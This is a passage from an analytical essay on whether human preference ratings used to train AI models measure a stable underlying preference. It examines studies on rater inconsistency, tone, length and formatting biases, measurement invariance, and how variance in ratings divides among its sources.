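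They don't conclude that the scale is bad, and it may still be a useful summary. Whether life satisfaction includes a lack of regret depends on what the term should mean. But the data rule out a single quantity called life satisfaction that accounts for how all five items relate to mortality.

### An invented example for human feedback

Suppose raters give each answer an overall score and also say how likely they would be to use it. On a standard scale, the two ratings have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. The developer rewrites a random half of the answers in a more confident tone, without changing their content, and the overall score rises by 0.40.

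If tone works only through one underlying preference, that preference has risen by 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50, and willingness to use the answer must rise by 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. Suppose willingness rises by only 0.05, which would imply that the preference rose by about 0.05 / 0.6 = 0.08. If the developer has enough ratings to rule out chance, the model fails, because the same preference can't have risen by both 0.50 and 0.08.

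In practice, the developer can't work out the loadings from two questions alone, because their correlation of 0.48 would be the same if the loadings were swapped. The developer could add a third question, or use the second version of the test with another kind of rewriting. Suppose that correcting factual mistakes raises the two responses by 0.48 and 0.36, a ratio of 4 to 3, whereas the confident tone raised them in a ratio of 8 to 1. A single latent variable would produce the same ratio in both cases, whatever the loadings.

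### What the test can and can't show

The test assumes that each response rises linearly with the latent variable. Rating scales often break this assumption at the top. If most answers already get the highest mark for usefulness, rewriting them can't raise their marks much, and the test may reject a model that is otherwise correct. A choice between two answers isn't a continuous score, so a developer would need to adapt the test, for example by comparing effects on the log-odds of choosing an answer. The version that uses estimated loadings can also wrongly reject the model if two questions share a source of error, such as similar wording.

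A rejection rules out only a single latent variable with the structure the test assumes. Raters with two stable preferences would fail the test, as would a rubric whose criteria have little in common. Raters who construct a new preference for each question could also fail it.

Passing the test with a single treatment is also limited evidence for the structural interpretation, because that treatment may happen to affect all the indicators in proportion. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore recommend testing many treatments and outcomes before accepting it. Even if the indicators do share a cause, it could be a first impression that the rater forms while reading rather than a prior preference.

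### Scores against choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two common ways of asking for feedback, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, while another thirteen compared the answers in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each case. The results implied by the scores matched those of the direct comparisons for only 40.6% of the pairs.

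Most of the disagreement involved ties, which are easy to produce when about 80% of answers score above 4. For 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other picked a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners for only 14% of the pairs. When both picked a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Raters who used the same method also disagreed a lot. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the scores and the choices agree 63% of the time (40.6 + 45/2). The scores and the choices each combine three people's judgments, which should make them less noisy than one person's choices, so the method may still have made some difference. But ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of the inconsistency that Bansal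 and colleagues attribute to the method.

Another part of the study comes closer to the test described above. The researchers trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people then judged the selected answers against those of a stronger model. When people compared answers, the score-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the choice-trained one raised it by 11.2. When people scored answers, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3. With a single latent variable, the ratio of the second gain to the first should be roughly the same under both methods, but it was 2.1 when people compared answers and 0.9 when they scored them. This is only weak evidence for more than one latent variable, because with 553 prompts each win rate has a margin of error of about four points.

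*JudgmentBench* had 51 lawyers each score legal work with a rubric on some tasks and compare pieces in pairs on others. The work came from an AI model that the researchers had asked for excellent, good or intermediate quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the comparisons and 0.15 for the rubric scores. The gap was smaller for single judgments, where the work intended to be better won 67% of direct comparisons and 54% of comparisons based on rubric scores.

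A single latent variable could still explain this difference if rubric scores load weakly on it, because a weak indicator responds weakly to every manipulation. Checking this requires a second manipulation, but the researchers applied one only to the comparisons. The better work was usually longer, so they rewrote the worse pieces to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better work was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps good work as much as being shorter hurts it. If lawyers had also scored the rewritten pieces with the rubric, the researchers could have checked whether the ratio of the length effect to the quality effect was the same for both methods.

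### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. They then asked crowdworkers whether each answer contained factual errors, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The results, leaving out answers that refused the request, were:

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
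|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' figures comes from at most about 60 answers, so the differences between them are uncertain. But the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is too large to attribute to the small samples.

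The effect of a confident tone on ratings is a bias of the instrument, because tone doesn't make a statement true. It appeared even though crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up. But the finding is compatible with a common cause, since a confident tone may improve a rater's general impression of an answer, which then raises the overall score and makes errors harder to notice.

Another result supports this explanation. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. They reported more factual errors in these answers, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. If a general impression affects every judgment, the judgments may pass the test for a common cause without measuring accuracy.

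The order of the questions matters too. People who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. A researcher who asks everyone every question may therefore create some of the correlation that looks like a common cause. The version of the test without loadings depends only on averages, so a researcher could avoid this problem by giving each question to a separate random group.

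### Length, formatting and order

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey respondents sometimes favour the first or last option they see. This is the easiest bias to handle. *DIAL* (2026) describes how a Bradley-Terry model can include display order as a separate term. If being shown first adds 0.2 to the difference between two scores, the first of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time. Swapping the answers reverses the advantage, so the developer can estimate and remove it while still assuming a common cause.

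The order of the answers made no measurable difference to votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes and found that the model in the first position won 49.94% of the time.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for length, vocabulary, other formatting and the model that wrote it. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with that much more bold text would win about 53% of the time. The association was much weaker among people who had exchanged several messages with the models before voting, though these people had chosen to continue the conversation and may have differed in other ways.

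Bold text may sway people who skim, or better models may organise their answers more clearly. If formatting were only a distraction, adjusting for it should bring the ranking of models closer to their results on tests of ability. Across 38 models, the adjustment instead lowered the ranking's correlation with a broad index of such tests from 0.72 to 0.70.

Zilinskas and colleagues say that distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Such an experiment would show whether bold text wins votes, but people might vote for it because it helps them find what they need. To call the effect a bias, a developer would also need to know how well people can use the answers.

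The evidence that people prefer longer answers is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. On Compar:IA, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. These results seem to fit a desire for enough detail better than a constant preference for long answers.

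*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they want in general with how they rate particular answers. In PRISM, 1,396 people first said how important seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, were to them, and then rated 29,347 answers. Their ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey did not cover, as with text features that the researchers had designed to represent the seven attributes.

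People who gave an attribute high priority favoured answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that attribute, but not answers that scored higher on the matching text feature. So some of the apparent conflict between what people said and what they rewarded may come from the text features, which are poor measures of what people perceive. Written comments were more informative about length. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

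### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies tests every combination of several kinds of rewriting and several questions to raters. An experiment could start with a set of answers and make four new versions of each: one with a mistake corrected, one with a more confident tone, one with added length but no new information, and one with bold text added. Separate random groups of raters would then answer different questions about all the versions. The results would form a table of effects with a row for each kind of rewriting and a column for each question.

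If there is one latent variable, each question's row is a multiple of the same pattern, and if there are two, such as trust in an answer and enjoyment of it, each row is a mixture of two patterns. The researcher can add a new question, use two of the rewritings to estimate how it depends on the latent variables, and predict the effect of the other two rewritings on it. This prediction should fail if there is no common cause.

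| Explanation | What the researcher changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the instrument | The interface, such as the order of the answers or the facts supplied to raters | The unexpected effect shrinks or reverses |
| Several latent variables | The question | A few patterns from earlier questions predict the new effects |
| No common cause | The question | Earlier effects don't predict the new ones |

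To test why raters favor confident answers, the researcher could give some raters a list of the errors in each answer. If the confident versions then lose their advantage in overall score, the tone had kept raters from noticing mistakes. If they keep it, raters probably like the tone for its own sake, which would point to a second latent variable. To compare scores with choices, the researcher should have the same people use both methods and repeat some judgments with each. The researcher can then compare how often the two methods disagree with how often repeated judgments disagree within each method.

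The hardest explanation to establish is that there is no common cause. Three latent variables can fit any table with three questions, so the researcher needs more questions and more rewritings than the number of latent variables a defender might propose.

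## Whether raters hold a stable preference before they are asked

If raters already have a preference, they should usually give the same answer when a developer repeats a question or rewords it without changing its meaning. Few datasets allow this check, because raters seldom judge the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats and near-repeats in two datasets that come close to allowing it, PRISM and PluriHarms, and concluded that raters are often inconsistent. Some of their examples are striking, but several of their main figures measure something other than raters changing their minds.

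### Four kinds of response and four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from no signal to a strong one. Developers learn nothing about what a rater values from a non-attitude, and they learn only about the considerations that came to mind at the time from a constructed preference. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as a scale the rater misunderstood. A genuine preference is a real attitude, although the rater may not have fully worked it out.

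They propose four checks to tell these apart:

- **Time.** Does the rater give the same judgment of the same item on another occasion?
- **Wording.** Does the judgment survive a rewording that keeps the meaning?
- **Order.** Does it change when the two answers swap places?
- **Related items.** Does the rater take a coherent position across different items that involve the same value?

In their scheme, failing the first check suggests a non-attitude, and failing the second suggests a constructed preference. The distinction is not this clean, because on Zaller and Feldman's account a constructed preference can also change when the wording stays the same. The checks also miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while other raters take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

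### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM's participants rated models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to nearly identical prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found that 136 of the 683 candidate pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

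They then kept only the pairs with the same prompt, answer and model, which left 44. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. After reading each case, they classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another had given 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In one of the artefacts, the model had repeated the prompt, and the rater scored the reply 47 one time and 1 the other.

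The 57% is a share of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because they were inconsistent. They don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so readers can't tell from these figures how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They acknowledge this limitation in an appendix.

The classification also rests on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so, unsurprisingly, all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. But a rater might call an adequate greeting perfect because nothing needs fixing, or mediocre because nothing stands out, which would be a constructed preference by the researchers' own definition.

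Of the 136 pairs in the larger group, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have scored the two answers differently because one was better.

### What else was on the screen

Even the 44 exact repeats may not have been scored under the same conditions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that up to four different models answered each opening prompt and that participants scored these answers together. The same plain greeting might score lower beside three warmer ones than beside three clumsy ones. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't require the other answers to be the same, so some of the differences in score could come from those answers.

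After the opening turn, participants saw two answers at a time, both from the model they had scored highest. If that model produced the same text twice, the two copies would count as a repeat even though the rater saw them side by side. Some of the 44 cases look like this. In one, a user thanks the model for its advice, and a reply that mentions investing gets scores of 100 and 50. That reply is so specific that it is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. Giving two copies different scores may reflect carelessness or an attempt to break a tie, but it doesn't show that an opinion changed over time. The "Hello" case is stronger evidence because no screen showed more than two answers from the same model, so at least one of its three scores came from a different screen.

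Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The 56% probably comes from a much larger set in an appendix, with 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold and an inconsistency rate of 55%. They don't explain there where the extra pairs came from. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each with up to four answers to the opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so there are up to 48,066 pairs of answers to identical prompts. If these account for most of the larger set, the 55% mainly measures how often raters thought one answer was clearly better than another.

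### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measures how harmful people think it would be for an AI to answer a given prompt. In the study, 100 Americans rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with child trafficking. The median participant took 65 minutes.

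Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for similar prompts. Seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to compare, which gave 673 pairs of scores. In 240 of these (36%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

But only three of the seven pairs made what Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent requests. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. If a rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, their appendix counts the response as consistent. There were 106 such responses, all of which also count among the 240 inconsistencies. Leaving them out reduces the rate from 36% to 20%. (The main text defines these categories differently, but the reported averages fit the appendix's definitions.)

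The three equivalent pairs are more informative:

| Subject of both prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores were over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these pairs, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the large gaps as evidence that raters construct their judgments from surface wording.

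The prompts about the app don't support this well. The two wordings received almost the same average score, so neither made the request seem more harmful overall, and the differences in individual scores largely cancelled out. Random error would produce this pattern, but the wordings might also have affected different people in opposite ways. To tell which happened, we would need to know how much scores change when the wording stays the same.

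The reactor prompts are better evidence of a wording effect, because the average fell by 15 points. But the two prompts may not be equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output. Some raters may have seen sabotage in the first and recklessness in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people, using two reworded pairs. One pair showed a significant shift (p = 0.025), but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

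### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms favours one side, so averaging many ratings wouldn't remove its effect. They used three AI models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated this for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

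A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

The ratio doesn't use repeated questions, though. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous. A careful rater who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for self-harm methods will have high variance within that theme and count as inconsistent, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will count as consistent.

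The limits of the scale could also produce the correlation. Suppose a lenient rater gives the five prompts in a theme scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and gives five milder prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater sees the same differences between the prompts but scores each one 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The strict rater's scores for the theme are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100.

| | Variance within the theme | Variance across all ten prompts | Ratio |
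|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 250 | 917 | 0.27 |
| Strict rater | 80 | 684 | 0.12 |

The strict rater appears more than twice as consistent only because the top of the scale compresses the scores for the theme more than the other scores. Dividing by each rater's own variance was supposed to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't remove this effect. The effect depends on the themed prompts being more harmful than the others, and it would reverse in a theme where most scores are near zero. Checking whether the correlation weakens or reverses in the mildest themes would therefore help show how much of it comes from the scale.

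The practical consequences also look smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average scores by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points, half of that gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report in the abstract that filtering changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 prompts when they used only the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the abstract's figure comes from. Discarding the consistent raters also changes verdicts, so discarding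 half of the raters at random might do so too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters using choice blindness, a method from psychology. In the original version, experimenters asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

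Wu recruited 50 people online, each of whom compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of each person's comparisons, the page showed the answer they had rejected. In 91% of these 200 trials, the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name to Venus. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

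Failing to notice the swap is weaker evidence against a prior preference than answering the same question differently a second time would be. To notice it, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked and trust their memory over what the page showed. Someone can forget which text they picked and still have a stable preference for it. Wu never showed anyone the same pair twice, so we don't know how many would have changed their choice.

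Some participants remembered more than they reported. Eleven objected to at least one swap, and another nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications referred to the content of the answer the person had originally picked, even though the page showed the other one. Wu considers hidden awareness irrelevant in practice, because developers collect only the choice. But the participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary rating tasks don't swap anything.

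The experiment gives a reason to distrust written justifications, since people readily justified choices they hadn't made. It would be stronger evidence that raters construct preferences when asked if the swaps changed later choices, as they did in a follow-up to the face experiments that Wu cites. A later section covers the reward models Wu trained on deliberately swapped labels.

### Asking the same question again

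The most direct evidence is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

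Raters preferred the same answer again in 68% of cases (51 of 75). The figure was 74% (34 of 46) when they had originally called that answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few judgments, the difference could be chance.

The other 32% includes participants who said the second time that the answers were about the same, as well as those who reversed their preference. Still, this is a lot of change over three days, especially as people were judging answers to their own questions, which should be easier than judging answers to a stranger's.

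The first and second views can both explain the 68%. Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody calls the answers the same. If everyone has a weak preference and picks their favourite 80% of the time, a person's two judgments will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In Converse's model, the same figure means that 36% of judgments come from fixed opinions and 64% are guesses.

Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both predict that all three judgments will match 52% of the time. For five matching judgments, they predict 33% and 40%, so a researcher would need many repetitions, and by then people might remember their answers.

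Stable group results give little evidence about whether any one rater had a preference before being asked. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of different ways to place advertisements in chatbot answers. Estimates of the overall preferences from two random halves of the data had a reliability of about 0.97. That is useful to a developer who wants to know what the group prefers on average, but a large group can produce the same percentages every time even if many of its members would change their answers.

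### Distress as a possible cause of drift

In 2026 researchers hypothesized that long periods of stressful or distressing work gradually shift raters' preferences, so that their choices partly reflect how they feel. The researchers offer predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no evidence yet that this happens.

If working conditions affect raters' judgments, raters who work under similar conditions would shift in the same direction, and averaging their choices wouldn't remove the shift. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material and having everyone judge the same ordinary comparisons before and after. If the hypothesis is right, the judgments of raters who saw distressing material would shift more. This would show that a rater's state affects judgments, though a rater could have a stable preference and still be too tired or upset to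 apply it well.

### Separating the explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues consider inattention as one of several rival explanations for their results. They argue against it on the grounds that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and depends on the content and wording of the prompts. The first point is reasonable, though passing a few checks doesn't guarantee attention throughout an hour of rating. The second is less convincing, because the link with content comes partly from their own classification and the wording results have no baseline for random error.

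Random utility models assume that people have fixed preferences and make random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth training on. They object that a random utility model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from being swayed by wording. They are right about the usual data, but a study could distinguish the three by combining repeated questions, reworded questions and an option to decline.

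The repeated questions provide the missing baseline. Suppose a score is the sum of a rater's lasting judgment of the item, an effect of the wording on that rater, and a momentary error. If the wording effects and errors are independent and have variances σ_w² and σ_e², then

variance of the difference, same wording = 2σ_e²

variance of the difference, new wording = 2σ_e² + 2σ_w²

If the variance between exact repeats is 400 and the variance between reworded items is 500, wording accounts for only a fifth of the variation between reworded items. In the PluriHarms data, 17% of scores for equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. That would be good evidence of a wording effect if only 3% of exact repeats differed as much, but no evidence if 17% did.

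Letting raters decline to answer helps separate weak preferences from guesses. Researchers should offer this option to a random half of the raters and keep it separate from the option to call a tie, since a rater can firmly believe that two answers are equally good. Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice.

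| Explanation | Exact repeats | Reworded questions | Option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answers match about as often as coin tosses would | No less stable than exact repeats | Many decline, and the remaining answers are much more stable |
| Weak preference with random error | Close calls change most | No less stable than exact repeats | The remaining answers are somewhat more stable |
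| Constructed preference | Answers depend on what earlier questions brought to mind | Less stable than exact repeats, often in a predictable direction | Few decline, because their answers feel sincere |
| Inattention | Answers change even when one option is obviously bad | No less stable than exact repeats | Careless raters may decline at random |
| Scale use | Scores change, but the ranking of the answers doesn't | The ranking still doesn't change | Little effect |

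To check for effects of scale use, the researcher would also need to ask raters to choose between the same answers, keeping the rival answers constant. To check for inattention, the study should include some obviously bad answers, such as one that only repeats the prompt.

A basic check of whether raters answer consistently would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Rewording the questions takes more care, because a small change can add a criterion. A rater with a stable preference could answer "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" differently, because the second also requires completeness.

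## Whether disagreement between raters is error

A rater who gives the same answer every time can still disagree with everyone else. Standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared preference, but it can have at least three causes. Some of it is random error, as when someone skims an answer and clicks the wrong button. Some comes from different preferences, as when two people understand the question in the same way but one wants a short answer and the other a detailed one. Raters may also be answering different questions because they understand a word such as "helpful" differently.

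Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but does not reduce real differences in preference. If raters understand the question differently, Ghafouri and colleagues argue, the developer should improve the question. The causes can also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the material, the task or the rater, notes that an ambiguous text can lead different groups to consistently different readings.

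### Consistent raters who measure different things

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that they failed an exam. Answer A explains the rules for retaking it, and answer B consoles the student. Two raters are asked which answer is more helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and always picks A, while the other takes it to mean "supportive" and always picks B. Both raters are perfectly reliable, and they might even agree that A is more informative and B more supportive.

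Psychologists would say that the question lacks *measurement invariance*, the condition that an instrument measures the same construct in the same way across people or groups. For raters in group g, the reflective equation with a constant added is

x_g = ν_g + λ_g η + ε_g

Here η is the construct, λ_g is the loading, ε_g is the error and ν_g (nu) is a constant, the score the group gives when η is zero. Full invariance requires the same construct, loadings, constants and error variances in every group. If one group is simply stricter, its ν is lower. If it avoids the ends of the scale, its λ is smaller. In the exam example the problem is more basic, because η stands for information in one group and support in the other.

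*Differential item functioning* is a failure of invariance in a particular question, where people from different groups have different chances of giving a certain answer even though they have the same level of the attribute. For example, a pacifist and a soldier may be equally dominant but respond differently to "I would make a good military leader". Researchers can detect this by matching people on their answers to other questions about the same construct, but many preference datasets record only one overall choice per pair. So if two groups choose differently, researchers can't tell whether they want different things or understand the question differently.

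In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) had 170 people judge social media posts using several statements, such as "This post encourages violence" and "This post shows bigotry", and compared the structure of the answers across groups. They report that judgments varied with raters' age and personality. But each person saw only one hateful post and one neutral post, so the differences may be specific to those posts. Giving raters a shared definition doesn't guarantee agreement. In an earlier experiment that Sang and Stanton describe, people who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions partly towards it, but their agreement was still very low (0.29, where 1 is perfect).

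A larger dataset lets researchers separate raters' strictness from other differences between them. In the Measuring Hate Speech project, 11,143 people rated social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) estimated how hateful each comment was and how strict each rater was, both with a reliability of 94%. Some people are therefore consistently stricter than others, and a developer can adjust for this.

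Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used these human ratings to examine nine AI models as raters. Their model gives the log-odds that a rater picks one response option rather than the next one down:

log-odds = θ − δ − α − τ − μ

The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, and the threshold between the two options is τ. The rater's severity, α, is how hateful a comment must be before the rater calls it hateful. The term μ is an extra adjustment for one rater on one question, so it captures differential functioning. It would be zero if raters differed only in severity.

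All nine AI models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. But 30 of the 90 adjustments for particular questions were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about nine at most. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their severity predicted, and were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally and the overall label more broadly. A single correction for severity would make one of these errors worse.

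The AI models agreed well with each other on the violence question (0.758), even though the estimated thresholds for its response options were out of order. In the correct order, "strongly agree" would require a more violent comment than "agree". These results concern AI raters and may not carry over to people, but they show that agreement and invariance are different.

### Dividing up the variance

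Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. *Generalizability theory* divides that term among its sources, such as raters, tasks and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the theory to 120 essays by learners of Chinese, whose scores could depend on both the writing task and the rater. Once researchers know how much error each source contributes, they can calculate how many raters or tasks they need for reliable scores.

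Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives an example with simulated data. Three raters score 120 requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. The variance has three parts:

- **0.871** comes from differences between the requests, which is what the researcher wants to measure.
- **0.145** comes from some raters being stricter than others.
- **0.391** is the remainder, which includes random error and any tendency of particular raters to favour particular requests.

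If the same raters score every request, strictness doesn't affect the ranking. The reliability of an average over k raters is then

0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/k)

This gives 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. If different raters score different requests, strictness also matters, because a request may score badly just because its rater is strict. Adding 0.145 for strictness to the 0.391 lowers the figures to 0.62 and 0.83. Strictness cancels out in pairwise comparisons.

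The remaining 0.391 can't be divided into preference and error, because each rater scored each request only once. If a rater gives a request one point more than its overall quality and the rater's usual strictness would predict, the rater may have a lasting preference for that style of request or may have misread it. A second score would help distinguish these, because a lasting preference should raise both scores and a one-time error only one. With single scores, the reliability is 0.69 whether the 0.391 is entirely preference or entirely error.

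Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, collected the second score. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, and repeat the ratings a week later. Half were told to follow their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variance | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between images that raters agree on | 0.46 | 1.18 |
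| A rater's lasting preference for particular images | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| A rater's general generosity | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.65 | 0.48 |

If the women had rated the artworks only once, the second and fourth rows would have been combined into a single remainder of about 2.0. A researcher who called all of it error would have mislabeled two-thirds of it. The artworks' average ratings would still have looked highly reliable (0.92), even though any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

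Repeated ratings have limits. People may remember their first answer, although *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory has little effect when they rate nine or more items. A lasting difference between raters also needn't be a matter of taste. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women how much people in general would like each image. Lasting differences between raters were still about twice as large as the differences between artworks that raters agreed on (0.97 against 0.45). Because these women were all estimating the same thing, they couldn't all be right when their answers differed, so some of the lasting differences must have been mistakes.

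This method also cannot detect a bias that all raters share. Kishore simulated AI scores that were biased toward longer requests, and the analysis counted the resulting variance as real differences between the requests.

### Three psychiatrists

One might expect experts to agree more than crowdworkers, especially about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated the same 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings.

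Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.22–0.56.

According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in the detailed results it was marginally greater on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. By this measure, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically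 significant (p = 0.022) but small.

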